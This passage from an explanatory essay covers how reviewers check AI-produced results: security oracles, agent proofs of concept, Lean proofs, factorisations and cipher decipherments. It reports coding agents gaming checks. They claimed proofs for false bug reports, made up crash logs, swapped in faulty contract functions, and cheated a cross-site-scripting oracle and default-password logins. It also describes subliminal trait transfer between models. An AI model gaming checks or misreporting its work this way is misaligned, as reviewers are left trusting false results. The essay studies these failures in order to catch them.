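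Antiproof has two levels of proof. A *proof of vulnerability* is a test that makes a specially prepared copy of the program crash when the program breaks a security rule. A *proof of exploitability* is an attack on a realistic, running copy that gives the attacker a new capability. The system found proofs of vulnerability for 1,212 of the 17,574 candidates and proofs of exploitability for 510. The gap was much wider for some projects. In FreeBSD, an operating system, it found 180 proofs of vulnerability but only 3 of exploitability, and in QEMU it found 36 proofs of vulnerability and none of exploitability. Some of the bugs without a proof of exploitability may be impossible to exploit, and for others the system may have failed to build the attack, but the totals don't show how many bugs are in each group. Antiproof also searches for patterns that it has learned from known vulnerabilities,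 so it may miss new kinds of flaw. It detected 64 of 66 flaws in a separate test, but all of those were already public.

### Reviewing the oracle instead of each finding

Shakevsky and colleagues argue that oracles like theirs remove the need for a person to review every finding. Their reasoning starts from the small number of things that an attacker can gain. Antiproof has oracles for six of them: running code, reading files, writing files, making the server send requests, getting past a login, and putting the service out of action. If *C* is one of these capabilities, *E* the test environment and *π* the proposed proof, the oracle returns

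*O*<sub>*C*</sub>(*E*, *π*) = 1 if *π* demonstrates *C* in *E*, and 0 otherwise.

This definition does not include the type of flaw. To test whether an attacker can run code on the server, for example, the oracle places a small script there that writes a random secret to a specific file. If the secret later appears in the file, the oracle reports that the attacker ran the script, whether through a memory error or a badly checked input. This one oracle can confirm flaws from nine of the ten classes of weakness that attackers exploited most in 2025. A person can therefore review a few oracles, plus one test environment for each program configuration, and use them to check thousands of candidates.

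The saving could be large. The whole scan of 50 projects cost $2,828, while Contrast Security calculated a cost of $128,000 for having engineers sort the findings from a single application. But an error in an oracle does more damage than an error in a single review. If 10,000 false candidates reach an oracle that wrongly accepts 1% of them, it confirms 100 flaws that don't exist. The script test could produce such an error, because an attacker who could read the script and write to the file could copy the secret across without running any code. The reviewer therefore has to check that the access rules on both files prevent this.

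The argument also depends on a realistic test environment. In Antiproof, an AI model prepares the environment and uses the project's documentation to work out what an attacker could reach, and people review the result. The crash tests behind the 1,212 proofs of vulnerability benefit less from this review because each needs its own environment. From the 510 proofs of exploitability, the team picked 100 findings for manual review and had received 12 CVEs by the time of publication. The paper does not report how many of the 100 were false.

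Reviewers have to judge separately whether a confirmed capability matters. Dolan-Gavitt notes that the software on many home storage devices is designed to let users read any file, so retrieving a planted secret from one would only confirm an intended feature.

### When a pass misleads

An agent that judges its own proof of concept often accepts an invalid one. Zhao and colleagues gave AI coding agents 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large programs, and asked for either a working proof of concept or a statement that none was possible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a supposed proof for 92 of the 96 false reports. OpenAI's Codex did so for 82.

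Claude Code also produced a proof for 94 of the 96 true reports, so its claim of success barely helps distinguish true reports from false ones. If 15% of incoming reports are real, about 15% of those for which it claims success will be real too. When the researchers checked its proofs for the true reports, more than half did not properly demonstrate the bug.

AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. One reads the report and the code and rejects claims that are plainly wrong. Another writes and runs the proof of concept. A third, the evidence checker, has no access to the second agent's reasoning. It first states what sign would show the bug, then copies the proof of concept into a fresh workspace, runs it again and looks for that sign in its own results. It also checks whether a real user or attacker could create the same conditions.

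The version of AnyPoC built on Claude Code accepted 14 of the 96 false reports, and the version built on Codex accepted 4. On the same 15% assumption, a report that passes has about a 46% chance of being real with the Claude Code version and 74% with the Codex version. But they also rejected 28 and 33 of the 96 true reports, respectively, so a rejection alone is not enough reason to close a case.

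The comparison somewhat favours AnyPoC because it had already rejected half of the false reports during an earlier search. It still rejected 40 and 47 of the 48 in the other half, which came from users of the programs. On average, AnyPoC rejected 87 false reports. The first agent caught 62.5 of these by reading alone. The separate checker caught only 6.5, but those had got past the other two agents and would otherwise have gone to a person.

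An agent may describe a crash that never happened or attach a log that it made up. Reviewers can catch this by running the proof again in a fresh environment and ignoring all output that came with it.

A proof can also succeed because it tests something other than the real program. Zhao and colleagues rejected proofs that were standalone programs imitating the software under test. *SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler version in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. A model would write a test that replaced one of the contract's functions with a faulty version, and the test would then demonstrate the fault in the replacement.

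Their system guards against this by comparing the test with a list of the contract's real functions. It removes any replacements and points the test back to the original code. It then compares the contract's state before and after the attack. To check a report that anyone can take over a digital item, for example, the test records the item's owner, carries out the attack and looks up the owner again.

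To test these safeguards, the researchers repaired 139 faulty contracts but left the bug reports unchanged. For 64 of them, the system still produced a test that ran without errors, although the reported bugs were gone. The before-and-after comparison rejected 63 of those 64 tests. On a second set of 100 repaired contracts, 57 tests ran and the comparison rejected 56.

Chen and colleagues got weaker results on findings from six automatic analysis tools. Experts agreed with 75% to 80% of the confirmations they sampled, compared with over 98% on the original benchmarks. One tool's reports were so short that the model often misinterpreted them, which accounted for 14 of the 20 false confirmations examined for that tool. The comparison is also less mechanical than checking for a planted secret, because a model chooses which values to compare and judges whether a change supports the report.

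**Unrealistic settings.** Dolan-Gavitt advises changing default passwords before testing, because agents otherwise "solve" many targets by logging in as the administrator. Such a login shows how the test installation was set up, but it is not evidence of the reported flaw. The reviewer should compare every setting the proof requires with how people normally run the program.

**After a crash in the test harness alone**, the reviewer still has to send the input through the full program. A *harness* is a small program that calls one part of the software directly, so it can pass that part a value the full parser would have rejected, as happened with the palette lookup. It may also run with privileges that an attacker would not have.

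Agents sometimes find it easier to satisfy the oracle than to attack the target. One of Dolan-Gavitt's validators tested for *cross-site scripting*, a website flaw that lets an attacker's script run in a visitor's browser. The validator opened a link from the agent and watched for a pop-up message. It did not check the type of link, so an agent submitted one that contained the script itself, and the message appeared without the website being involved. In another version, the developers had switched off a protection that keeps websites apart, and an agent cheated by rewriting the browser's history. Planted secrets are harder to cheat because an agent can't easily guess a long random string.

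**The wrong flaw.** The planted secret may leak through a flaw the report doesn't mention. Oke and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle doesn't show which flaw caused an effect, so when they tested for a particular vulnerability, they also checked that the successful request used the right part of the application and method of attack. A reviewer can repair the reported flaw and run the attack again. If the secret still leaks, the application has a real problem, but the report hasn't identified it correctly.

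### When a failure misleads

A failed reproduction is weak evidence that a flaw doesn't exist, even for published vulnerabilities. Dang and colleagues had two groups of security researchers try to reproduce the same 150 vulnerabilities, all with CVEs and published proofs of concept. Using only the reports, the researchers reproduced 42. After adding missing information and repairing the code, they reproduced 76 of the 108 that had failed (70%), bringing the total to 118.

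Suppose a reviewer receives those 150 real vulnerabilities mixed with 850 false reports that can never be reproduced, so 15% of the reports are real. After the first attempt, 958 reports have failed, of which 108 (11%) are real. After the repairs, 882 still fail, of which 32 (4%) are real. A report that fails once is therefore only slightly less likely to be real than before the attempt, but one that still fails after the repairs is much less likely to be. The study covers vulnerabilities from 2003 to 2024, many in old software, so its rates may not apply to a new report about a current version.

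An incomplete proof of concept was the most common reason for the early failures. For 27 vulnerabilities, the researchers filled the gaps by combining several reports about the same flaw. For another 37, they used a language model to infer missing details, such as the operating system. They also used models to diagnose errors in nine cases and rewrite outdated code in three. They could not trigger one well-known Linux flaw until, with a model's help, they found that they had the wrong version of a compiler.

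Proofs that ran as code were much easier to fix than written instructions for clicking or typing. In the end, 4 of 83 code-based proofs failed, compared with 28 of 67 instruction-based ones. A maintainer is therefore more likely to get a usable test by asking for a script instead of a description.

Most of the final failures occurred because the researchers could not set up the software. Some of it was closed-source and they could not install it, and in other cases the vulnerable version or one of its dependencies was no longer available. Missing settings can also make a reproduction fail. If the image parser uses a palette only when somebody turns on support for an old file format, a reviewer who builds it with the standard options will never run the faulty code. Before recording a failure, the reviewer should confirm that the program reached the function named in the finding, for example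 by having that function print a message.

Automated attempts fail for similar reasons. Sajadi and colleagues examined 25 of AXE's failures, many of which had several causes. In 15, the system misidentified what the flaw allowed, for example by trying only to read files when a flaw might let an attacker create or delete them. In 11 it attacked the wrong part of the application, and in 11 it missed a necessary condition, such as logging in or changing a setting first. In one run it sent badly formed requests, got no useful response and treated this as evidence that defenses were blocking it.

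Ulysses made a similar mistake with a program called rConfig. Without the advisory, it found the faulty code and a component that protected other parts of the program from the same attack, but it never established that an attacker could reach the unprotected part. When Oke and colleagues gave it the findings of an ordinary scanning tool, which included the right line of code, it produced a working attack.

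Reproducing a fault that depends on timing takes many runs. Suppose two parts of the image viewer use the same palette, and the program crashes only if one of them deletes it just before the other reads it. If this happens in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no crash in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the crash occurs once in 100 runs on average, the chance of not seeing it is 37% in 100 runs and 5% in 300. A memory-error detector slows the program and can change how often the deletion comes just before the read, so it is sensible to test with and without the detector, and on machines with different numbers of processors.

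### What "not reproduced" entitles a reviewer to write

A reviewer who could not reproduce a fault can report what they tried and what they did not see. For the timing fault, the entry might read, "No crash in 300 runs of version 2.4 on 64-bit Linux with standard options. Known bad input detected. Not tested on Windows." A reader can infer that a fault occurring in more than about 1% of runs under those conditions is unlikely, and that whether it occurs on Windows is still unknown. Calling the finding a "false positive" is a stronger claim and requires a reason why the fault can't occur, such as a check that every input must pass.

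The system described in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels a finding "exploitable", "conditionally exploitable" (the attack needs particular inputs), "library risk" (the program includes a risky component but offers no way to attack it), or "non-exploitable". When the system can't run a test, it lists the conditions that remain unresolved. Reviewers who use this scheme should add a label for findings that nobody could test, because otherwise those findings are likely to end up under "non-exploitable".

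One proposal specific to AI findings is that reporters submit their prompt as evidence, so that a reviewer can run the search again. This would test whether the AI system repeats its claim, but a model can repeat a false claim every time. Zhao and colleagues describe a false report about Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. The report treated an operation in the programming language Rust as unsafe, but the language's rules had changed. A model that had learned the old rules could make the same claim in every run.

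A model may also fail to find a real flaw again when it is rerun. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos about a thousand times, for a total of $20,000, in the search that found the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. If only one of those runs had found it, a reviewer who ran the prompt once would have had about a 0.1% chance of finding it again. The reviewer could still confirm the bug by sending the right network traffic to an affected machine, which would crash it.

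The prompt can still be useful background. It may show which version of the code the model was given, and whether the reporter asked the model to look for flaws or told it to assume that one existed. If a batch of reports came from a prompt that told the model to assume a flaw, the reviewer has reason to expect few of the reported flaws to be real.

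## Checking proofs, factorisations and decipherments that nobody can follow

Some results come with a *certificate*, a piece of data that makes them easy to check however someone found them. The simplest certificate is a pair of factors. To factor 8,051 by hand, a person can try dividing it by each prime in turn until the twenty-third, 83, works. Someone given the factors 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. For a number with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take an enormous amount of computing, but a laptop can still multiply them in an instant.

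### Factors and counterexamples

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from a list published years ago as a challenge. Weis (2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*. A reader with a pocket calculator can check the first and last digits. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391. The factors begin 6.36607 and 6.47218, whose product is about 41.202, and RSA-896 begins 41202. These partial checks would catch most misprints, but only the full multiplication confirms the result.

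The reviewer should also check that the factored number is the one on the challenge list, because anyone can multiply two large primes and then announce the factors of the product.

Correct factors don't confirm any account of how someone found them. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asks whether the researcher who factored RSA-260, a challenge number slightly smaller than RSA-896, really used just "good old pencil and paper". Correct factors also don't show that other numbers can be factored. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explains why ordinary computers still can't factor RSA-2048.

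A counterexample can also be a certificate. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much the map stretches a tiny volume around a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first one. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* presents a map in three variables that has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). No map can undo this one, because the output doesn't show which of the three points was the input. To check the counterexample, a reviewer only has to expand one determinant and substitute three points.

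The post calls this verification extremely quick but says that the construction looks like a "massive miracle". The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, so more than a thousand coefficients had to cancel. The post gives the number as 1,299, but the formula beside it gives 1,329. This slip doesn't affect the counterexample, because the check doesn't use the count.

### What a proof assistant checks

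Establishing a general claim usually takes a proof, although a single counterexample can refute it. An AI-written proof may be too long or strange for anyone to follow. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Most of its code helps people or AI systems write the proof. Mistakes in that code do little harm because a much smaller part of the program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof.

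The kernel compares each step with a short list of rules. In a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, it uses the definition of addition, which has two clauses: *n* + 0 is *n*, and *n* plus the successor of *m* is the successor of *n* + *m*. The kernel rewrites 2 + 2 as the successor of 2 + 1, then as the successor of the successor of 2 + 0. Since 2 + 0 is 2, the result is 4. A research proof may need millions of such steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way. Kernels can have bugs, so a cautious reviewer can also check the proof with a second kernel written by other people.

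The kernel establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. People still have to read the statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms it relies on.

A term's formal definition can differ from its everyday meaning. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The familiar rule *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is false for Lean's natural numbers, since 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. A correct theorem about subtraction may therefore not mean what a reader assumes.

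Checking the axioms is easier, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. Any others need an explanation, and one called sorryAx means the proof has a gap.

The statement's assumptions may also contradict each other. For example, Lean would accept a proof of this toy theorem: "Suppose a counter always shows 0 or a positive whole number, and goes down by at least 1 every second, forever. Then 0 = 1." A counter that starts at 7 reaches 0 within seven seconds and can't go lower, so no such counter exists, and anything follows from assuming that one does. In a long statement about curves or fluids, a contradiction like this can be hard to see. The reviewer can guard against it by asking for a worked example that satisfies all the assumptions. Deriving a few known facts from the statement and trying to prove its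 opposite also help.

Even when a formal statement's assumptions are consistent, it can differ from the problem that was meant. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The version Aristotle proved allowed the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. With these 1s, 5 is 4 + 1 and 6 is 4 + 1 + 1, but without them the smallest powers are 3, 4, 7 and 9, and no sum gives 5 or 6. Paul Erdős and his co-authors had also posed the harder version without the 1s, which Aristotle's proof did not settle.

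Such errors are not new. In 1986, Pelletier published a set of test problems for theorem-proving programs, and Sutcliffe later corrected Problem 62. The problem appeared both as an ordinary logical formula and in the clause form that many such programs use. The formula was a theorem, but the clause version was not.

### The force in the Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, is to determine whether motion that starts smoothly can break down by reaching infinite speed. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them is enough. Versions A and B require a proof that the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Versions C and D require a proof that the motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside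 force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of statements C and D of the problem. A group with about 10,000 AI agents working at the same time found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

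The result does not refute A or B, because an external force acts on the fluid in C and D but not in A and B. A reader could easily miss this, since the abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a fluid that "starts from rest and develops unbounded velocity in finite time" without mentioning a force. But a fluid at rest needs a force to start moving, and the theorem on the same page includes one.

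The force also has to be smooth, and most of the difficulty lies there. The paper points out that any flow satisfies the equations if one defines the force as whatever is left over. A much simpler equation shows why this matters. Suppose that a speed *u* changes over time according to

*u*′ = *u*² + *f*,

where *u*′ is the rate of change and *f* is the outside force.

- If *u* = 2/(1 − *t*), the speed becomes infinite at time 1. Here *u*′ is 2/(1 − *t*)² and *u*² is 4/(1 − *t*)², so *f* must be −2/(1 − *t*)². The force becomes infinite too, so the breakdown is no surprise.
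- If *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), then *u*′ and *u*² are both 1/(1 − *t*)². They cancel, so *f* is 0 at all times. The speed still becomes infinite, and this time the force can't explain it.

OpenAI's proof achieves a similar cancellation in a real fluid equation, where the leftover force is smooth but not zero. The fluid forms a shrinking, spinning column, and pulses around its edge cancel the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

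The theorem describes the velocity only up to time 1, when the breakdown happens, but requires the force to be smooth at all times, including time 1 and later. Requiring a smooth force only before time 1 would be a small change to the formal statement, but it would make the theorem almost worthless, because the analogue of the first toy solution would satisfy it. The kernel would accept a proof of that weaker theorem too. So a reviewer who can't follow the paper's 160 or so pages should compare the formal theorem with the official problem line by line, especially the conditions on the force.

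### What a correct proof threatens

A reviewer can know exactly what a theorem says and still not know what it means in practice. This happened in November 2026, when Anthropic published quantum algorithms that solve some of the problems underlying *lattice cryptography* much faster than cryptographers had believed possible, at least for extremely large inputs. Lattice cryptography protects messages using hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers designed it to withstand future quantum computers, and one of its standards, ML-KEM, already protects connections in most web browsers. Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) describes ten days of alarming rumours and points out that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a cipher.

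The results are *asymptotic*, which means they describe how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger. To see why the results may not matter at a given size, suppose that an old attack takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps and a new one takes 2<sup>16(log₂ *n*)²</sup>, where *n* is the size of the problem. These formulas are invented, but they have roughly the same form as the real ones.

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
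|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>128</sup> steps | 2<sup>1,024</sup> steps |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>2,048</sup> steps | 2<sup>2,304</sup> steps |
| 65,536 | 2<sup>32,768</sup> steps | 2<sup>4,096</sup> steps |

The new attack is far better at the largest size and useless at the smallest, but a theorem about growth would be true in both cases.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says that the real standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. A panel of cryptographers examined the new algorithm for the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They estimate that attacking even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures, would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations. They also note that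 these two standards become more secure by adding components, each of size 256. The proven speed-up applies as the size of each component grows, which never happens in either standard.

To produce this estimate, the panel had to optimise the attack for the sizes in use and then work out how much effort it would take, using AI models to help. Checking the proofs more carefully would not have produced it. The estimate could also change while the theorem stays the same, because the panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon. They leave open whether the improvements will reduce the effort needed to break the systems that people use.

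### Whether a clearer retelling is evidence

Experts may come to understand a result that nobody can follow at first. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that Claude discovered. One of the problems it speeds up is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Textbook algorithms take about *n*² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. The new algorithm lowers the exponent to 1.9992, although many researchers had assumed that nobody could lower it at all. For a list of a million numbers, *n*² is about 1% larger than *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>, so the result matters for theory but not for software.

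The authors worked to understand the algorithm, then simplified, strengthened and extended it. In their account, the main idea is fairly easy to state. A known method for multiplying large tables of numbers computes every entry of the answer, even if only some are needed. The new algorithm leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. The authors had tried similar approaches with different starting formulas and failed. Claude's version works because it starts from a 1981 formula that has the right gaps. Known methods for converting one problem into another then extend the speed-up to 3SUM and many other problems.

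An explanation like this gives a reviewer more to check. A specialist can ask why the older formulas failed, whether the new one really has the gaps, and whether each conversion works. Answers that fit are evidence for the finding, but readability is not, because a model can write a clear account of something false. After Wen and colleagues trained models to please people who had only a few minutes to check answers, those people accepted more wrong ones.

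A retelling can also differ from the original. Someone simplifying a proof might repair a mistake without noticing, which would make the new proof sound even though the original is flawed. They might also introduce a mistake, which could make a correct result look wrong. The reviewer therefore needs to know which version a check covers. In this case Claude verified the main results of the authors' own paper in Lean, so the formal check applies to the version people will read.

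Researchers have tried to train models to give answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model, the "prover", to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller "verifier" to judge its solutions. In some rounds they rewarded the prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In others they rewarded it for wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, which then trained on those solutions. Over time the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also judged solutions from the rounds that rewarded correctness more accurately, even though no people had taken part in the training.

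Provers trained in this way solved fewer problems than those trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding this loss by using two models. One finds the answer, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer. This resembles what Alman and Vassilevska Williams did by hand, and it carries the same risk that the rewritten solution differs from the original.

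A safer approach is to train a model to produce certificates, which are evidence that its answers are right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and certify its answer. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the certificate is the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 84 must also divide the left side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. Since 6 divides both numbers, it is the greatest. The reviewer doesn't need to trust the model or find its explanation clear. But this method requires knowing what a certificate for the problem would look like, and nobody knows that for most open questions.

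### How long a coded message has to be

Old ciphers usually lack a certificate because everyone who knew the answer is dead. The main evidence for a decipherment is that the deciphered text makes sense. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long a message has to be for that evidence to be convincing.

In a *simple substitution* cipher, each letter always stands for the same other letter, so a key is one arrangement of the alphabet. There are 26! arrangements, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 2<sup>88.4</sup>. Picking out the right one therefore takes 88.4 bits of information.

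The message supplies that information because English is predictable. If all letters were equally likely and independent of their neighbours, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Real English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, since *u* nearly always follows *q* and many other letters are easy to guess. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is called *redundancy*. Of the 2<sup>4.7*n*</sup> possible strings of *n* letters, only about 2<sup>1.5*n*</sup> make sense, so a random string makes sense with probability of about 2<sup>−3.2*n*</sup>.

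A wrong key turns the message into something close to a random string. The expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English is therefore

2<sup>88.4</sup> × 2<sup>−3.2*n*</sup> = 2<sup>88.4 − 3.2*n*</sup>.

This equals 1 when *n* = 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters, a length that Shannon called the *unicity distance*. With 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys would make sense, although many of them give the same text because they differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. With 40 letters, the expected number is about one in 800 billion. The redundancy figure is approximate, so 28 letters is only a guide.

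The same calculation works for other ciphers. Playfair, a nineteenth-century cipher, replaces letters two at a time using a five-by-five square. It has about 2<sup>79</sup> keys, which gives a unicity distance of about 25 letters. ScienceBlogs' *Konstantin Hamidullin solves 26 letter Playfair challenge and sets new world record* (2019) describes the solution of a 26-letter message, barely above that limit. A wrong reading could easily have made sense at that length, but the person who set the challenge was alive and knew the answer.

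### Counting the solver's choices

Shannon's calculation covers only the choice of key. Solvers of historical ciphers often make other choices, and a reviewer should count those too.

In the autumn of 2026, people using AI models solved dozens of old ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking to find the solution, then spent some evenings reviewing it and asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model both transcribed the symbols from a blurry copy in a 1969 journal and broke the code.

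That makes the transcription part of the result. If ten smudged symbols could each be one of three characters, the solver has 3<sup>10</sup> possible transcriptions, which adds about 16 bits of choice. Five more letters of deciphered text offset this, so a message of two dozen lines is easily long enough. A reviewer could still ask somebody to transcribe the symbols without seeing the solution. The message describes the positions of French and allied troops, so a historian could also compare it with other records from 1809.

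Choices that a solver can make afresh at every letter weaken the evidence for a decipherment far more than choices made once. Suppose the solver of a substitution cipher can pick from three readings for each symbol, perhaps to allow for odd spelling. That adds 1.6 bits of choice per letter, which cancels half of the 3.2 bits of redundancy and raises the unicity distance from 28 letters to about 55. With nine readings per symbol, the added choice is almost exactly 3.2 bits. It then offsets the evidence from each new letter, so no message is long enough to establish that the solution is correct.

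The composer Edward Elgar sent the Dorabella cipher to a friend in 1897. If it is the simple substitution cipher it appears to be, its 87 symbols should be enough to allow only one sensible reading. In 1970 the musicologist Eric Sams proposed a solution with 109 letters, suggesting that Elgar had used phonetic shorthand to explain the extra ones. But a solver who can add letters and interpret sounds has many ways to turn nonsense into English. Codebreakers have not generally accepted his solution or any other.

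Sounding right is a weak test even when no cipher is involved. Pasanek and Curtis (2017), in *False or “Incongruous” Solutions*, cut up sonnets and asked people to put the pieces back together. Many produced lines that sounded plausibly like Shakespeare but were not in the original.

### The Urquhart ciphers

By contrast, the solver had few choices with two ciphers by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. In 1653 Urquhart published a book containing 32 short petitions, and an 1834 edition prints two lines of 32 numbers each after them. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 found a rule in 44 minutes. For each number in a line, the reader goes to the petition in the same position, counts that many words, and takes the first letter of the word reached. The first line decodes to "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", which fits Urquhart's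 royalist politics, and the second line rhymes with it.

The probability that a random string of 64 letters would make sense is about 2<sup>−205</sup>. Even if Claude had tried a billion wrong rules, the chance that any of them would produce a sensible text would be about 2<sup>−175</sup>. The rule left almost nothing to adjust, and the one exception Jaff mentions is a Latin phrase that has to count as a single word.

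The second cipher, from a book of 1652, takes more judgement. It has 285 numbers, and its rule uses pages where the first cipher used petitions. Claude produced a royalist prayer in eight rhyming lines, but the decipherment had several flaws. At 44 of the 275 readable positions, the right word was one to three places away from where the number pointed. Nine letters in the fifth line made no sense, and after them every number pointed to the page before the expected one.

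At 3.2 bits each, 275 letters supply about 880 bits of evidence. Choosing which 44 positions to adjust, and moving each by up to three words in either direction, uses about 290 of those bits and leaves nearly 600, far more than chance could explain. If Claude had been free to move up to three words either way at every position, it would have had seven candidates for each letter, or 2.8 bits of choice, and almost all the evidence would have been lost.

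Another reason to believe the solution is that, at 231 positions, the number points to the first word on the page that starts with the required letter. Someone writing the cipher by hand would look for the first suitable word, whereas a wrong rule would often lead to later ones. Eight of the nine unreadable letters follow the same pattern, so probably the rule still applies there and the nonsense comes from Urquhart or the printer.

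A commenter at Schneier on Security (2026) then pointed out that the British Library's copy of the 1653 book lacks the first cipher, and another replied that the National Library of Scotland's copy has it. The second commenter obtained scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow and checked the hardest part of the second cipher, where the same nine letters appeared, CONERTHTO. The page numbers in that copy run continuously, so a missing or repeated page can't explain the shift. In November David Oranchak, who makes videos about codebreaking, worked through both solutions and found that both appear correct.

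One commenter suggested reading the nine letters as "Conerth to", with Conerth as a variant spelling of a family name. This may be right, but almost any pronounceable string could be an unusual name, so the suggestion adds no support for the solution. Claude left the letters unread, which is better evidence that the solution is honest.

A reviewer can also ask the solver to test the key on text that was not used to find it. The solver works out the key from half of the message, writes it down, and applies it unchanged to the other half. Agreement between people who worked separately is similar evidence. Scientific American reports that at least three independent efforts deciphered the first three messages of Kryptos, a coded sculpture at the CIA's headquarters.

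The successes of 2026 are weak evidence about ciphers in general, since people chose many of the ciphers for being easy to check. Jaff told Claude to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, a guide to choosing problems for AI, the historian Breen (2026) says the most important question is whether somebody can clearly prove or disprove a solution.

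### Results that only a repeat can confirm

Some strange results can't be checked in the way a factorisation, a proof or a decipherment can. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one AI model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

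A reviewer can't check the result by reading the numbers, because they contain no visible reference to owls. The evidence is a comparison between students, so the reviewer has to repeat the experiment with controls.

| Student's training data | Why it is needed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the owl-loving teacher | This is the claimed effect | Strong preference for owls |
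| Numbers from the same model without the owl instruction | Training on any numbers might change the answers | No comparable increase |
| The owl-loving teacher's numbers in shuffled order | The effect might depend only on which numbers appear | A much weaker effect |
| Numbers from a teacher built on a different model | The numbers might carry a meaning that any model can read | Usually no effect |

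The last comparison suggests that the numbers affect a student only if it started from the same model as the teacher or a close relative of it, and so that they don't contain a hidden message in the ordinary sense. The researchers also proved that if the teacher and student begin with the same internal settings, then under certain conditions one small step of training on the teacher's output can't move the student further from the teacher. A reviewer can check that proof, but the experiment involved many steps and filtered data, so the theorem makes the result less surprising without confirming it.

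Whoever repeats the experiment should choose the animal, the questions and the number of students before training begins. If a reviewer tests 20 animals and each has a 5% chance of showing an increase by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. A reviewer who picks the animal afterwards will therefore probably find an increase. The reviewer should also train several students on each kind of data, because asking one student the same question a thousand times measures that student precisely but doesn't show whether another would turn out the same way.

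A failed repeat counts against the finding only if the teacher and student began as the same model. The researchers usually saw no effect between unrelated models, so if a reviewer uses whatever model is at hand as the student and sees no change, the original finding may still be true.

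## Using other models as reviewers

Because engineers can't reproduce thousands of findings by hand, several companies now have other AI models review them first. Usually, one model proposes a flaw, another tries to refute it, a third removes duplicates, and a fourth attempts a proof of concept.

In the image parser, the first model might report that a pixel value of 200 causes a read past the end of a 16-colour palette. The second looks for a reason the report is wrong, such as an earlier check that rejects such images. If it finds none, the third may detect that twenty reports about twenty file formats all concern the same lookup. The last tries to build an image that triggers the bad read.

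### Cloudflare's harness

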